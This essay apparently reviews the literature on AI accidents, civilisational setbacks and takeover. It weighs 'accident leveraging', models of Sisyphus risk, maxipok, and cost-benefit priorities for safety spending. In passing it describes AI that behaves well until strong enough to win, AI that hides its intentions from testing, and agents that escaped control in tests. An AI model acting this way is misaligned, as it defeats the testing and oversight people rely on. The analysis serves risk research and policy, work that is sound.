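There is some evidence that safety work encourages companies to build more powerful AI. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, began as safety research and arguably made AI useful enough to sell. However, companies might have built powerful AI even without safe methods, in which case withholding those methods may not prevent it. When LessWrong users discussed *AI Safety*, one who works on alignment admitted that the criticism applied to their own methods, but added that people seemed to be rushing ahead even without promising methods.

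Another reader objected that the analogy badly misrepresents what some of the most worried people want. Yudkowsky, for instance, argues for halting AI development, which would bring the climber down instead of helping them climb, as chalk does.

### What happens after the first fall

The argument counts only the harm from the first failure. The philosophers call people "holists" if they accept that safety measures may make the first failure worse but judge those measures by everything that follows. Some holists think people will learn more from a serious failure than from a trivial one. Some expect AI's benefits to outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the philosophers regard as a gamble.

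Others think the worst will happen whatever people do, so people might as well prevent smaller accidents and save those lives. The philosophers give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, when the authorities can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but the authorities should clearly still do it. The philosophers reply that nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town. They add that an AI industry that looked safe would attract more money and might cause a disaster sooner.

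The paper compares safety measures to a climber's chalk, and replies to those who hope to learn from failure that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This seems to be the weakest step in the paper. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI companies keep their models, chips and staff after a small accident and can carry on from where they were. In that case, withholding safety measures adds an early accident without preventing the later, larger one. The early accident helps only if it makes people stop, slow down or learn something.

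The argument therefore relies on warning shots after all, and the two papers conflict about them. According to *AI Survival Stories*, a larger accident is more likely to cause a ban, up to the point where it destroys nearly everyone. If so, a safety measure that delays the first failure and makes it larger might also make a ban more likely. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider this reply in a footnote, where they call it somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer.

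### Letting accidents happen

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that greatly raising the chance of serious accidents is permissible for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. Cappelen and colleagues answer that accident leveraging doesn't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense of standing by when one could and should have helped. They want people to put more effort into turning an accident into good policy.

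This is a fair defence of preparing for accidents, but the original paper also says that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability to licensing. Licensing requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it, while liability lets the company release the model but makes it pay for any damage. The paper suggests liability partly because it is less likely to prevent accidents, which comes close to accepting more victims in return for a better chance of a ban.

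Vredenburgh explains why that is troubling. A regulator might believe that only an accident will win support for a ban, and therefore enforce safety rules loosely. This regulator would be treating the victims merely as a means, by counting on their suffering to change other people's minds. A regulator who relaxed the rules to help the economy would not be using anyone in this way, even if the same people died. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm that one foresees but doesn't intend. But the regulator who wants to help the economy isn't aiming at a ban, so it would be a matter of luck whether an accident helped bring one about. The philosophers' published reply to Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle but doesn't answer this objection.

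Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents give warning of every kind of danger. If AI slowly weakens society's resilience, as deregulation reduced the banks' reserves, the first accident large enough to alarm anyone might be the one that sets civilisation back.

Ethics aside, nobody can choose an accident of the right size. It would have to be frightening enough to cause a worldwide ban but mild enough to leave governments able to enforce one. The size of an accident depends on how far a fault spreads, which CrowdStrike did not know when it sent out its faulty update. Public reaction is just as hard to predict. The Three Mile Island accident injured nobody but helped turn Americans against nuclear power, while more than a million road deaths a year worldwide have not turned people against cars.

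Suppose that lax rules lead to one extra accident. It has a 70 per cent chance of being too small to matter, a 20 per cent chance of being large enough to prompt a ban without setting civilisation back, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a setback or worse. If half of the accidents in the middle group lead to a ban, the lax rules are as likely to cause a setback or worse as to produce a ban. These figures are invented, but there is no good evidence that the real ones are much better, and a policy of allowing accidents would need such evidence.

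Sterri and Skjelbred add that people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility if they then used it to argue for safety. They also warn that such an accident may never happen, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose building a movement around jobs instead. They expect rapid automation to anger workers in many countries at once, and think mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss as a technical glitch. Cappelen and his colleagues are sceptical. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in nineteenth-century England, did not stop mechanisation. Cappelen and his colleagues can find few lasting victories, one of which is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. American workers also have little influence over Chinese policy. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that mass unemployment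 could bring authoritarian governments to power or raise the risk of war.

A near miss that hurts nobody is worth welcoming, and it makes sense to have a proposal ready when one happens. This only works if companies report their near misses. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

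## How much a setback would cost the long-term future

On one influential view, an accident that killed a billion people and stopped AI development for decades could still matter far less than extinction. The best-known argument for this is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree. He reasoned that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of its possible history is still to come.

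Parfit expected people with very different values to share his view. Classical utilitarians care about total happiness, nearly all of which could lie in the future. Others care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and extinction would prevent the greatest achievements in all three. He was also right that most people disagree with him. The Psychologist describes a survey that asked members of the British public about a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the two was greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe.

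Some of Parfit's followers go further and conclude that disasters with survivors hardly affect the long-term future, because humanity would recover and have much the same prospects as before. Nick Beckstead disputes this in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He agrees that the long-term future matters most, but argues that disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people seem much more likely than extinction, and that civilisation might never fully recover from one. If such a disaster is 20 times as likely as extinction and has a 5 per cent chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, both contribute equally to the long-term risk. Those figures are invented, but Beckstead guesses that the two contributions are roughly comparable for most kinds of risk.

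Beckstead's main reason is that we know little about how civilisation progresses. Historians don't agree on why science, wealth and tolerance advanced so quickly in the past few centuries, and no disaster in that time has killed more than about 5 per cent of humanity. He compares us to someone looking after a sapling who knows almost nothing about trees, and who could not be confident that it would still grow into a giant redwood after losing 40 per cent of its branches. He makes a possible exception for AI, because it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser disaster.

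The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem in *High risk, low reward*. People who think extinction is likely have less reason to expect the immensely long future that Parfit described. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same chance x of extinction. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries like ours, is then

(1 − x) / x.

The future is worth four centuries if x is 20 per cent and 999 if x is 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks that the risk is high now and that the future is enormously valuable has to believe that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks this belief has little support. If he is right, a collapse that takes several centuries to reverse could be nearly as bad as extinction, because humanity could not expect to last much longer than that anyway. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent for two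 centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, the future is worth about 640 centuries, and Parfit's comparison largely holds.

### Going through the dangerous period twice

MacAskill accepts that the risk could fall, and he expects people to recover from almost any disaster. But a recoverable disaster would also matter if it destroyed both a trustworthy superintelligent AI and the knowledge of how to build one, because people would then have to repeat the dangerous period that the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. MacAskill calls this extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder up the same hill, and his worry about it led him to define catastrophic setbacks.

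In his model, p is the chance of an existential catastrophe on the first attempt, and q is the chance that a society that has avoided one later suffers a catastrophic setback. People then rebuild and face the same risk p on a second attempt. Humanity can fail the first time, with probability p. Or it can succeed, suffer a setback and fail the second time, with probability (1 − p) × q × p. The total risk is therefore

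p + (1 − p)qp.

If p and q are both 10 per cent, the total is 10.9 per cent, of which Sisyphus risk is 0.9 points.

Setbacks could also happen repeatedly. Write E for the chance that humanity eventually fails, however many attempts it makes. After a setback, people are back where they started and face E again, so

E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

With the same inputs, E is 11.0 per cent, only slightly higher than before, because two setbacks in a row are unlikely.

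In this example, reducing p by one percentage point lowers the eventual risk about ten times as much as reducing q by one point. Lowering p from 10 to 9 per cent brings the risk down from 11.0 to 9.9 per cent, while lowering q by the same amount brings it down only to 10.9 per cent. Reducing p has more effect because humanity faces p on every attempt, including the first, which is certain to happen. A lower q helps only if the first attempt would have succeeded, a setback would have followed, and the next attempt would have failed. In general, the ratio of the two effects for small changes is (1 − q) / (p(1 − p)).

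| Risk on each attempt (p) | Chance of a setback after success (q) | Eventual risk (E) | Value of cutting p, relative to cutting q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11.0% | 10 times |
| 10% | 50% | 18.2% | 5.6 times |
| 10% | 90% | 52.6% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 10% | 52.6% | 3.6 times |
| 50% | 50% | 66.7% | 2 times |
| 50% | 90% | 90.9% | 0.4 times |

Reducing q is the better choice only when setbacks are close to inevitable. Even so, Sisyphus risk can greatly change the importance of a particular danger. Ord put the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1 per cent. MacAskill supposes there is also a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that sets civilisation back after superintelligence arrives, and a 10 per cent chance that the next attempt fails. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, making nuclear war six times as important as it would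 be on Ord's figure alone.

MacAskill argues that even a trustworthy superintelligence might not prevent such disasters, because several rival states might control superintelligent AI, and the first few decades could be disorderly even if every system did what its owners wanted. AI might make pandemics easier both to detect and to cause. One commenter thought 10 per cent was too high for q, because robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a few AI systems could preserve nearly all of humanity's practical skills. This argument is strong once AI is self-sufficient, because machines would survive a plague that killed most people and could help the survivors rebuild. It is weaker for a nuclear war, which could destroy the machines too.

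### An accident before superintelligence

Most of the accidents that could cause a setback would happen before anyone had built superintelligent AI. An accident at that stage would postpone the first attempt without adding a second one, so MacAskill's formulas don't apply. Such a setback could even reduce the total risk.

*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short forum post that received no replies, describes a case of this kind, in which engineered diseases bring down civilisation this decade and AI development goes backwards for many decades. The disaster might have saved humanity from a misaligned AI, or only delayed the same fate by a century. The survivors might also have very different values and waste the future even if they solved alignment. A small extension of the model helps to separate these possibilities.

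Let r be the chance that people rebuild after the setback, and p₂ the risk of an existential catastrophe on their later attempt. Keeping p₂ separate from p allows the later attempt to be safer or more dangerous than ours. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* similarly separates today's time of perils from all future ones. If failing to rebuild is as bad as extinction, the expected loss after a setback is

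(1 − r) + r × p₂.

Without the setback, the expected loss would have been p. For example, if p is 10 per cent and civilisation has a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding, a later attempt that is twice as dangerous (a p₂ of 20 per cent) raises the loss from 10 to 24 per cent. If the later attempt is half as dangerous (a p₂ of 5 per cent), the loss is 9.75 per cent, slightly less than without the accident.

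The setback therefore always creates some risk that people will never rebuild, but it also replaces p with p₂, which may be lower. The drop from p to p₂ makes up for that risk only if p₂ is below (p − (1 − r)) / r. This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the first attempt would have been.

| Risk without a setback (p) | p₂ needed to break even if r = 95% | p₂ needed if r = 99% |
|---|---|---|
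| 2% | Impossible | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe should regard almost any setback as a loss for the long-term future, but someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is nearly certain should think that even a small improvement in p₂ would outweigh the risk of never rebuilding. They could therefore agree on how a setback would affect power and food supplies and still disagree about whether it would make humanity's long-term prospects better or worse.

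Neither side should treat this calculation as a reason to want an accident, because it leaves out everyone the accident kills. In the favourable example, hundreds of millions of people might die for an improvement of a quarter of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate p₂ nearly that precisely.

The calculation also uses the same values of r and p₂ for every setback. A two-year blackout that spared the chip plants would leave r close to 100 per cent, but p₂ might also stay close to p, because the same companies would soon resume the same race. A collapse lasting centuries would lower r and move p₂ much further from p, up or down.

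Other dangers would continue during the delay. Beckstead calls this a risky stall, in which scientific progress has stopped but people can still use the weapons they already have. Ord puts the combined risk of existential catastrophe this century from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change at about 3.5 per cent. At that rate, a 30-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, so the later attempt would have to be at least that much safer to compensate. The added risk could be lower if the setback also destroyed the weapons and laboratories, or higher if it led to war.

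### What survivors would know about alignment

The value of p₂ depends partly on how much people would remember about making AI safe. MacAskill expects them to lose almost all of this knowledge unless someone makes a special effort to preserve it. Researchers keep most of it on computers. A solid-state drive stores data as electric charge, which leaks away, so a consumer drive without power may start to lose its contents after a few years. Hard disks keep their data for longer, but their moving parts seize up. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has stored copies of its users' work in the Arctic on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Newer storage media made of quartz glass or DNA may also last, but a collapsed society probably couldn't read them.

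A surviving AI model file might still be useless. To run it, people would need working chips and compatible software, and some software won't start without contacting a company's server. They would also need skills that researchers rarely write down, such as interpreting a strange test result. Many survivors would know how to grow vegetables or repair an engine, but only a small community knows how to align AI. A disaster that killed 90 per cent of people would probably kill most of that community and leave the rest struggling to find food.

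Several readers of MacAskill's argument were more hopeful. One pointed out that a file can outlast every device it has been stored on, because people can easily copy it to a new one. The file would disappear only if society lost the ability to make drives and computers for long enough that every copy decayed. Another reader thought the most important ideas about AI would fit into a small book, if its owners were willing to do a lot of work to apply them.

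Survivors would also have strong reasons to search for old knowledge. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilisation, and investors could make fortunes by learning which technologies had succeeded. But what they found would speed up AI development as well as safety work. The commenter who expected this search worried that AI progress, already frighteningly fast, might be even faster the second time because everyone would know what AI could achieve.

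For this reason, the amount of alignment knowledge that survives may matter less than how it compares with surviving knowledge of how to build AI. The worst combination would be complete instructions for building powerful AI and none for controlling it. However, the commenter who suggested this comparison also wondered whether keeping the building instructions might help, since researchers need capable models to study. If a shortage of chips held back development, they could experiment on small models for years before anyone could train a dangerous one.

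Survivors might also rediscover alignment methods without finding old records. Some current methods, including those based on reinforcement learning, are closely related to the ones that make AI capable. A society that could build powerful AI might therefore have most of what it needed to align it. Losing the records would then be much less serious, provided the same methods work on superintelligent AI, which is uncertain.

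An accident in the near future would destroy less alignment knowledge than MacAskill's argument assumes. He imagines a society that has solved alignment and then forgets the solution. An accident before superintelligence would destroy unfinished research, which survivors might redo during the years it took to rebuild the chip industry.

### Risks that don't repeat

Another reply to MacAskill concerns what p means. People who say there is a 10 per cent risk of failure may mean that success depends on luck, as with a fair coin, which can land heads on one toss and tails on the next. Or they may mean that the outcome is already fixed but unknown, as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If that coin lands heads once, it will always land heads.

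Alignment could be more like the second coin. Perhaps a given method, with enough data, is bound either to work on superintelligent AI or to fail, and researchers don't yet know which. If people use it and survive, they will have learnt that it works, and a society that uses it again after a setback should also survive. Sisyphus risk would then be zero, however likely the setback.

The truth is probably a mixture. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the method is bound to fail, and otherwise a 5.3 per cent chance that it fails through bad luck. The risk on the first attempt is then 10 per cent. After a success, people know the method was not bound to fail, so the risk on a second attempt is 5.3 per cent. With a q of 10 per cent, Sisyphus risk falls from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.5.

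MacAskill agreed that the risk from alignment should be lower on a second attempt for this reason. He added that avoiding an engineered pandemic seems to depend more on luck, so a second attempt would face that risk in full.

This reply gives no reassurance about an accident before superintelligence, because nobody would have taken the gamble of building it yet. If the difficulty of alignment is fixed but unknown, the setback won't change it, and p₂ will equal p unless survivors approach the problem differently. With p and p₂ both at 10 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding, the expected loss is 14.5 per cent, which is 4.5 percentage points higher than without the setback. A delay reduces the risk only if people use the time to find out which methods fail, or if they become more willing to stop when they don't know whether a method will fail.

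### Memory, institutions and values

People who had lived through an AI disaster might be more careful with AI. Beckstead doubts that disasters teach general lessons. The influenza pandemic of 1918 gives people a reason to prepare for other pandemics, but it did little to prepare them for nuclear weapons. MacAskill doubts that it helped much even with Covid-19. One commenter replied that without earlier pandemics, scientists would not have developed vaccines so quickly.

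Survivors of an AI accident would at least learn a lesson about the right technology, though the lesson, like a ban, might be too narrow, and it could fade with time. People who rebuilt within 20 years would remember the accident, but if rebuilding took three centuries, people would know of it only from stories and might have forgotten what caused it.

Beckstead thinks the quality of the people and institutions that build AI matters more than extra time to prepare. He thinks it is hard to do useful work on a technology decades before it exists. He also considers a misaligned superintelligence much more likely if less thoughtful scientists build AI for an authoritarian government in a violent world. A reader objected that institutions might improve in the extra time after a disaster, as they have over the past few centuries. Beckstead agreed that they might, but saw no reason to expect a disaster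 to slow technology more than it slowed social progress.

Another reader pointed out that the Black Death left workers in Western Europe with higher wages and more freedom to move, and serfdom almost disappeared. Beckstead answered that the plague came before modern progress began, so it can't show that such progress would survive a similar shock. But the same reader also noted that crises tend to cluster. The First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 pandemic and the Second World War. If an AI accident led to a series of wars, the survivors might see AI mainly as a weapon they needed before their enemies had it.

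The size of Sisyphus risk depends heavily on whether people are now handling AI unusually well or unusually badly. MacAskill expects a different society to do worse, because he thinks ours is on course to do unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. As an illustration, he supposes a risk of 5 per cent now and 20 per cent on a later attempt. With a q of 10 per cent, Sisyphus risk would be about two percentage points, or 40 per cent as large as the original risk. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks today's companies are unusually reckless should expect a society picked at random to do better, and so p₂ to be lower than p.

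A setback could also make the future worse without causing an existential catastrophe. MacAskill suspects that this effect could be at least as large as the effect on existential risk, but he is unsure of its direction. The present world is unusually liberal and democratic by historical standards, so he expects a rebuilt one to be less so. Others have disputed this, and he does not think the argument is very strong.

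In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) discuss how the trauma of losing industry could make later disasters more likely, for example by helping a totalitarian government take over the world. A government with advanced AI might never lose power, so it could lock in the bad values that the disaster had produced. But losing industry would also delay AI, perhaps long enough for those values to fade first.

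The length of a setback could affect values and knowledge in opposite ways. After a collapse lasting ten years, most researchers and records might still exist, but frightened emergency governments might also still be in power when AI development resumed. After 300 years, those governments would probably be gone, along with almost all understanding of AI alignment.

Even a small change in values could outweigh the benefit of a safer second attempt. Suppose the rebuilt civilisation's future, if all goes well, is worth a fraction w of what ours would have been worth. The expected loss is then 1 − r(1 − p₂)w. In the favourable example, where r is 95 per cent and p₂ is 5 per cent, the setback has no net benefit if w is 0.3 per cent below 1.

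## What this implies for choosing safety work

A setback could be the most likely large-scale AI disaster without being the best one to work on first. The benefit of safety work also depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much of the risk the work removes. If P is the probability of a disaster, L is the loss if it happens, and s is the share of the risk that a given sum of money removes, then

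benefit = P × L × s.

Neglect affects s, because the first people to work on a problem can usually start with the cheapest and most useful measures.

Suppose a setback and a takeover each have a 10 per cent chance, and that a setback would kill half of the world's 8 billion people while a takeover would kill everyone. The expected losses are then 400 million lives from the setback and 800 million from the takeover. If the same spending would reduce either risk by the same proportion, using it to prevent takeover would save twice as many people alive today, in expectation. The gap is wider for the long-term future. In the less favourable example in the previous section, a setback added 14 percentage points to the expected long-term loss. A takeover that destroys all future value would be a loss of 100 points, about seven times as much.

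The ranking can change if a setback is much likelier or much easier to prevent.

| Chance of setback | Chance of takeover | Share of setback risk removed, relative to takeover | Better target for present lives | Better target for the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Equal | Takeover, by 2 times | Takeover, by 7 times |
| 30% | 10% | Equal | Setback, by 1.5 times | Takeover, by 2.4 times |
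| 30% | 10% | 3 times | Setback, by 4.5 times | Setback, by 1.3 times |
| 10% | 10% | 10 times | Setback, by 5 times | Setback, by 1.4 times |
| 5% | 20% | 3 times | Takeover, by 2.7 times | Takeover, by 9.5 times |

The assumed losses matter as much as the probabilities. A two-year blackout that killed 200 million people would also be a setback, but a takeover that killed everyone would kill 40 times as many. But if only a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, and the rest killed nobody, the average takeover would kill 2 billion people, half as many as the setback in the example. In that case, someone who cares only about deaths in the present generation should prioritise setbacks even if the two were equally likely. People who care about the long-term future would still prioritise takeover, because even if humanity survived, it would permanently lose control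 of its future and, with it, most of that future's value.

The 14-point figure is also only an example, but other people's guesses are in the same range. Denkenberger and colleagues polled people at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, who estimated on average that a worldwide loss of industry would destroy 16 per cent of humanity's long-term potential. Anders Sandberg, one of the four researchers, put it at 7 per cent. A takeover would be about 6 times as bad as a setback on the first estimate and about 14 times as bad on the second.

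### Bostrom's rule and its critics

Under Bostrom's simpler rule, maxipok, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By this rule, a setback matters only if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, so a blackout that killed 200 million people but left humanity's long-term prospects unchanged would be given no weight.

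Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from a research group that MacAskill helped to found, argues that the rule can recommend the wrong choice even to people who care mostly about the distant future. In its main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. But this government would also be permanently more authoritarian, which would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. Write P for the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the average value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript x means with the action, and b means without it. The action's total effect is

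(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The value of an intervention is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely plus the change in how good a surviving civilisation would be. With K_b set at 100, the world government gains 1 point from reducing the risk of catastrophe but loses 5 because the surviving civilisation would be worse, so it does more harm than good. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because that rule covers only the risk of catastrophe.

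The same formula applies to setbacks. Suppose a mild setback lowers the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 90 to 89 per cent, and also leaves harsh emergency governments in power that make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The total loss is about 5.5 points, and maxipok leaves out more than four-fifths of it. For the severe setback, the same 5 per cent reduction would raise the loss from 14 points, all from existential risk, to about 18. A takeover would then be five to six times as bad as the severe setback, instead of seven.

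Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. Forethought considers several arguments for this, including that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach the best kind of society. It replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Rival groups might also divide up the resources of space and use them very differently, so the future could be partly good. Forethought thinks that institutions or values are at least as likely to become permanently fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct.

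Several readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument on an online forum, defended the rule. One pointed out that Bostrom had called it a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. Critics would have to show that people who followed some other rule would make better choices. The same reader suspected that most permanent mistakes would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, in which case they already count as existential catastrophes. Another thought maxipok was easier to agree on, because China, Russia and the United States might promise not to end the world but are unlikely to agree about which values should last for ever.

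The last point is a good reason to keep extinction and takeover as the top priorities in diplomacy. It also supports preventing setbacks, since governments that agree on little else all want their power grids to work.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

Governments can justify spending far more on preventing disasters without accepting any theory about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that US agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 1.85 per cent chance of one in the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car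 accident over the same period.

They then consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade. They think it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point, and work out what that would be worth:

1. With at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people killed, each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying if a catastrophe happens.
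2. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a point therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even though every input is cautious. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. If it reduces the risk by half a percentage point, which the two philosophers consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. Also using a more typical value for a life and a lower discount rate raises that to more than 20 times.

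The weakest input is the assumed reduction in risk of a tenth of a percentage point. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement, and nobody has measured the effect. However, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, and that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only about one in 65,000.

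The method also makes setbacks and takeovers closer in importance. Lowering the probability of a setback that killed 4 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $590 billion to Americans on the same assumptions, even though such a setback would fall below Shulman and Thornley's threshold. The same reduction for a takeover that killed everyone would be worth about $1.2 trillion. A government that used this method would therefore care twice as much about such a takeover as about an equally likely setback, whereas someone focused on the distant future would care roughly seven times as much.

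Nuclear war is a useful comparison. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war this century is about 50 times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect cost-benefit analysis to give nuclear war a higher priority than a policy based on concern for the distant future would. AI accidents that set civilisation back should also rank higher under cost-benefit analysis, for the same reason.

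Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the distant future to accept this method in politics. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming disaster might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They also expect little extra safety from spending so much more, because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point. Similarly, a good manual backup for the power grid is worth less if the AI that runs the grid seldom fails.

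Economists have reached similar conclusions. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it models, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, 1 per cent would be about $300 billion a year.

### Which work helps with which disaster

Much safety work helps against both accidents and takeovers, so the choice between them is often less stark than the calculations suggest.

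| Work | Effect on accidents | Effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps, but honest mistakes remain | Helps directly |
| Testing and staged deployment | Help directly | Help less if an AI hides its intentions |
| Incident reporting | Helps directly | Helps if early attempts fail |
| Different AI models in different places | Limits shared faults | Uncertain |
| Manual fallback | Limits the damage | Makes people harder to blackmail |
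| Limits on automation in vital services | Help directly | Leave an AI with less to seize |
| Plans for restarting grids and growing food | Reduce deaths afterwards | Little, unless the takeover fails |
| Archives and refuges | Help survivors rebuild | Little, unless the takeover fails |

*Staged deployment* means releasing a system to a few users first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. It's cheap and works well for faults that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, it could probably have stopped after disabling about 85,000. Staging, like testing, does much less against an AI that behaves well until it is widely deployed.

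Incident reporting lets one company learn from another's accident. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that AI companies join a centre for sharing information about incidents, that governments and companies rehearse emergencies together, and that each incident get a formal review. It also recommends that the United States work with its adversaries on how to respond while an incident is under way. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), similarly calls for emergency plans, because failures of advanced AI could disrupt many essential services at once. The slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack suggests that such plans should cover emergencies in which nobody yet knows whose AI is responsible.

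Using several different AI models can reduce the shared faults that could turn a local failure into a setback. In the earlier example of two controllers, a tenth of failures had a common cause. Halving that share would make the system about as safe as halving each controller's failure rate. The benefit is smaller if the models were trained on similar data and have similar weaknesses.

But a diversity of AI systems can make takeover harder to prevent. Governments could watch a handful of AI developers more closely than a hundred, and each extra developer adds to the chance that someone builds a dangerous system. Utilities could reduce this conflict by using simple, separate software for their most important controls instead of many advanced models. Emergency off switches involve a similar trade-off, because disconnecting every AI at once could cause a setback. Being able to run services manually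 makes such a switch safer to use.

Work that helps only after a disaster reduces deaths and raises the chance of rebuilding, but doesn't lower the chance of a setback. Archives on microfilm or acid-free paper could last for centuries without electricity. An archive about AI should concentrate on how to control it, not how to build it. Refuges, which are like large bunkers stocked to help a small group survive and rebuild, would save very few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley therefore call them a "pure longtermist good" and think governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would buy extensive refuges.

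### The cost of preparing for a collapse

The intervention compared with AI safety in most detail is preparation for a long loss of electricity and industry. Denkenberger and colleagues mainly considered solar storms, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and pandemics, but people would need food and water whatever caused the blackout. Preparation is therefore useful even if AI never causes a blackout.

A proposed plan for emergency communication and preparation would cost about $30 million to $50 million. For $5 million of that, ten large radio stations with backup power could broadcast across oceans to 4,000 small receivers, each connected to a laptop and printer. About 80 per cent of people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without a vehicle. The first message would be that there is a plan and no need to panic. Later messages would explain how to make water safe, build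 a wood-burning stove, or convert a car so that cattle or horses can pull it. The rest of the money would pay for testing the instructions on untrained people and helping governments plan where everyone would go.

Preventing the blackout costs far more. Protecting the US grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and doing the same worldwide about $100 billion. Neither figure includes protection against software faults, which means much of the money would not stop an AI controller from damaging the equipment it operates.

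The researchers assumed that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. They assumed that AI safety would have received $3 billion, whereas less than $100,000 had gone directly into preparing for a loss of industry by 2021. This difference alone would make a dollar spent on preparation do 30,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. They ran the model with two sets of inputs.

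| Source of the main inputs | Chance that the next dollar does more good on preparation than on AI safety | The same for the 30 millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Largely the conference poll | Over 99% | 88% |
| Anders Sandberg | 99% | 50% |

AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when Denkenberger and colleagues set between four and seven of the most important inputs to pessimistic values at the same time. They still consider AI safety the more important problem overall and think it should get more money in total. They argue only that the first few tens of millions of dollars spent on preparation would be unusually cost-effective. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to food supplies after a nuclear winter or an abrupt change in climate.

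These results deserve caution. The researchers have ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that works on this kind of preparation, though two of them had also published on AI safety. Poll respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject. The results also depend on what counts as money already spent. The researchers note that work on organic farming and on open designs for basic machinery might be worth tens of millions of dollars to survivors, which would greatly reduce the advantage of the first dollar.

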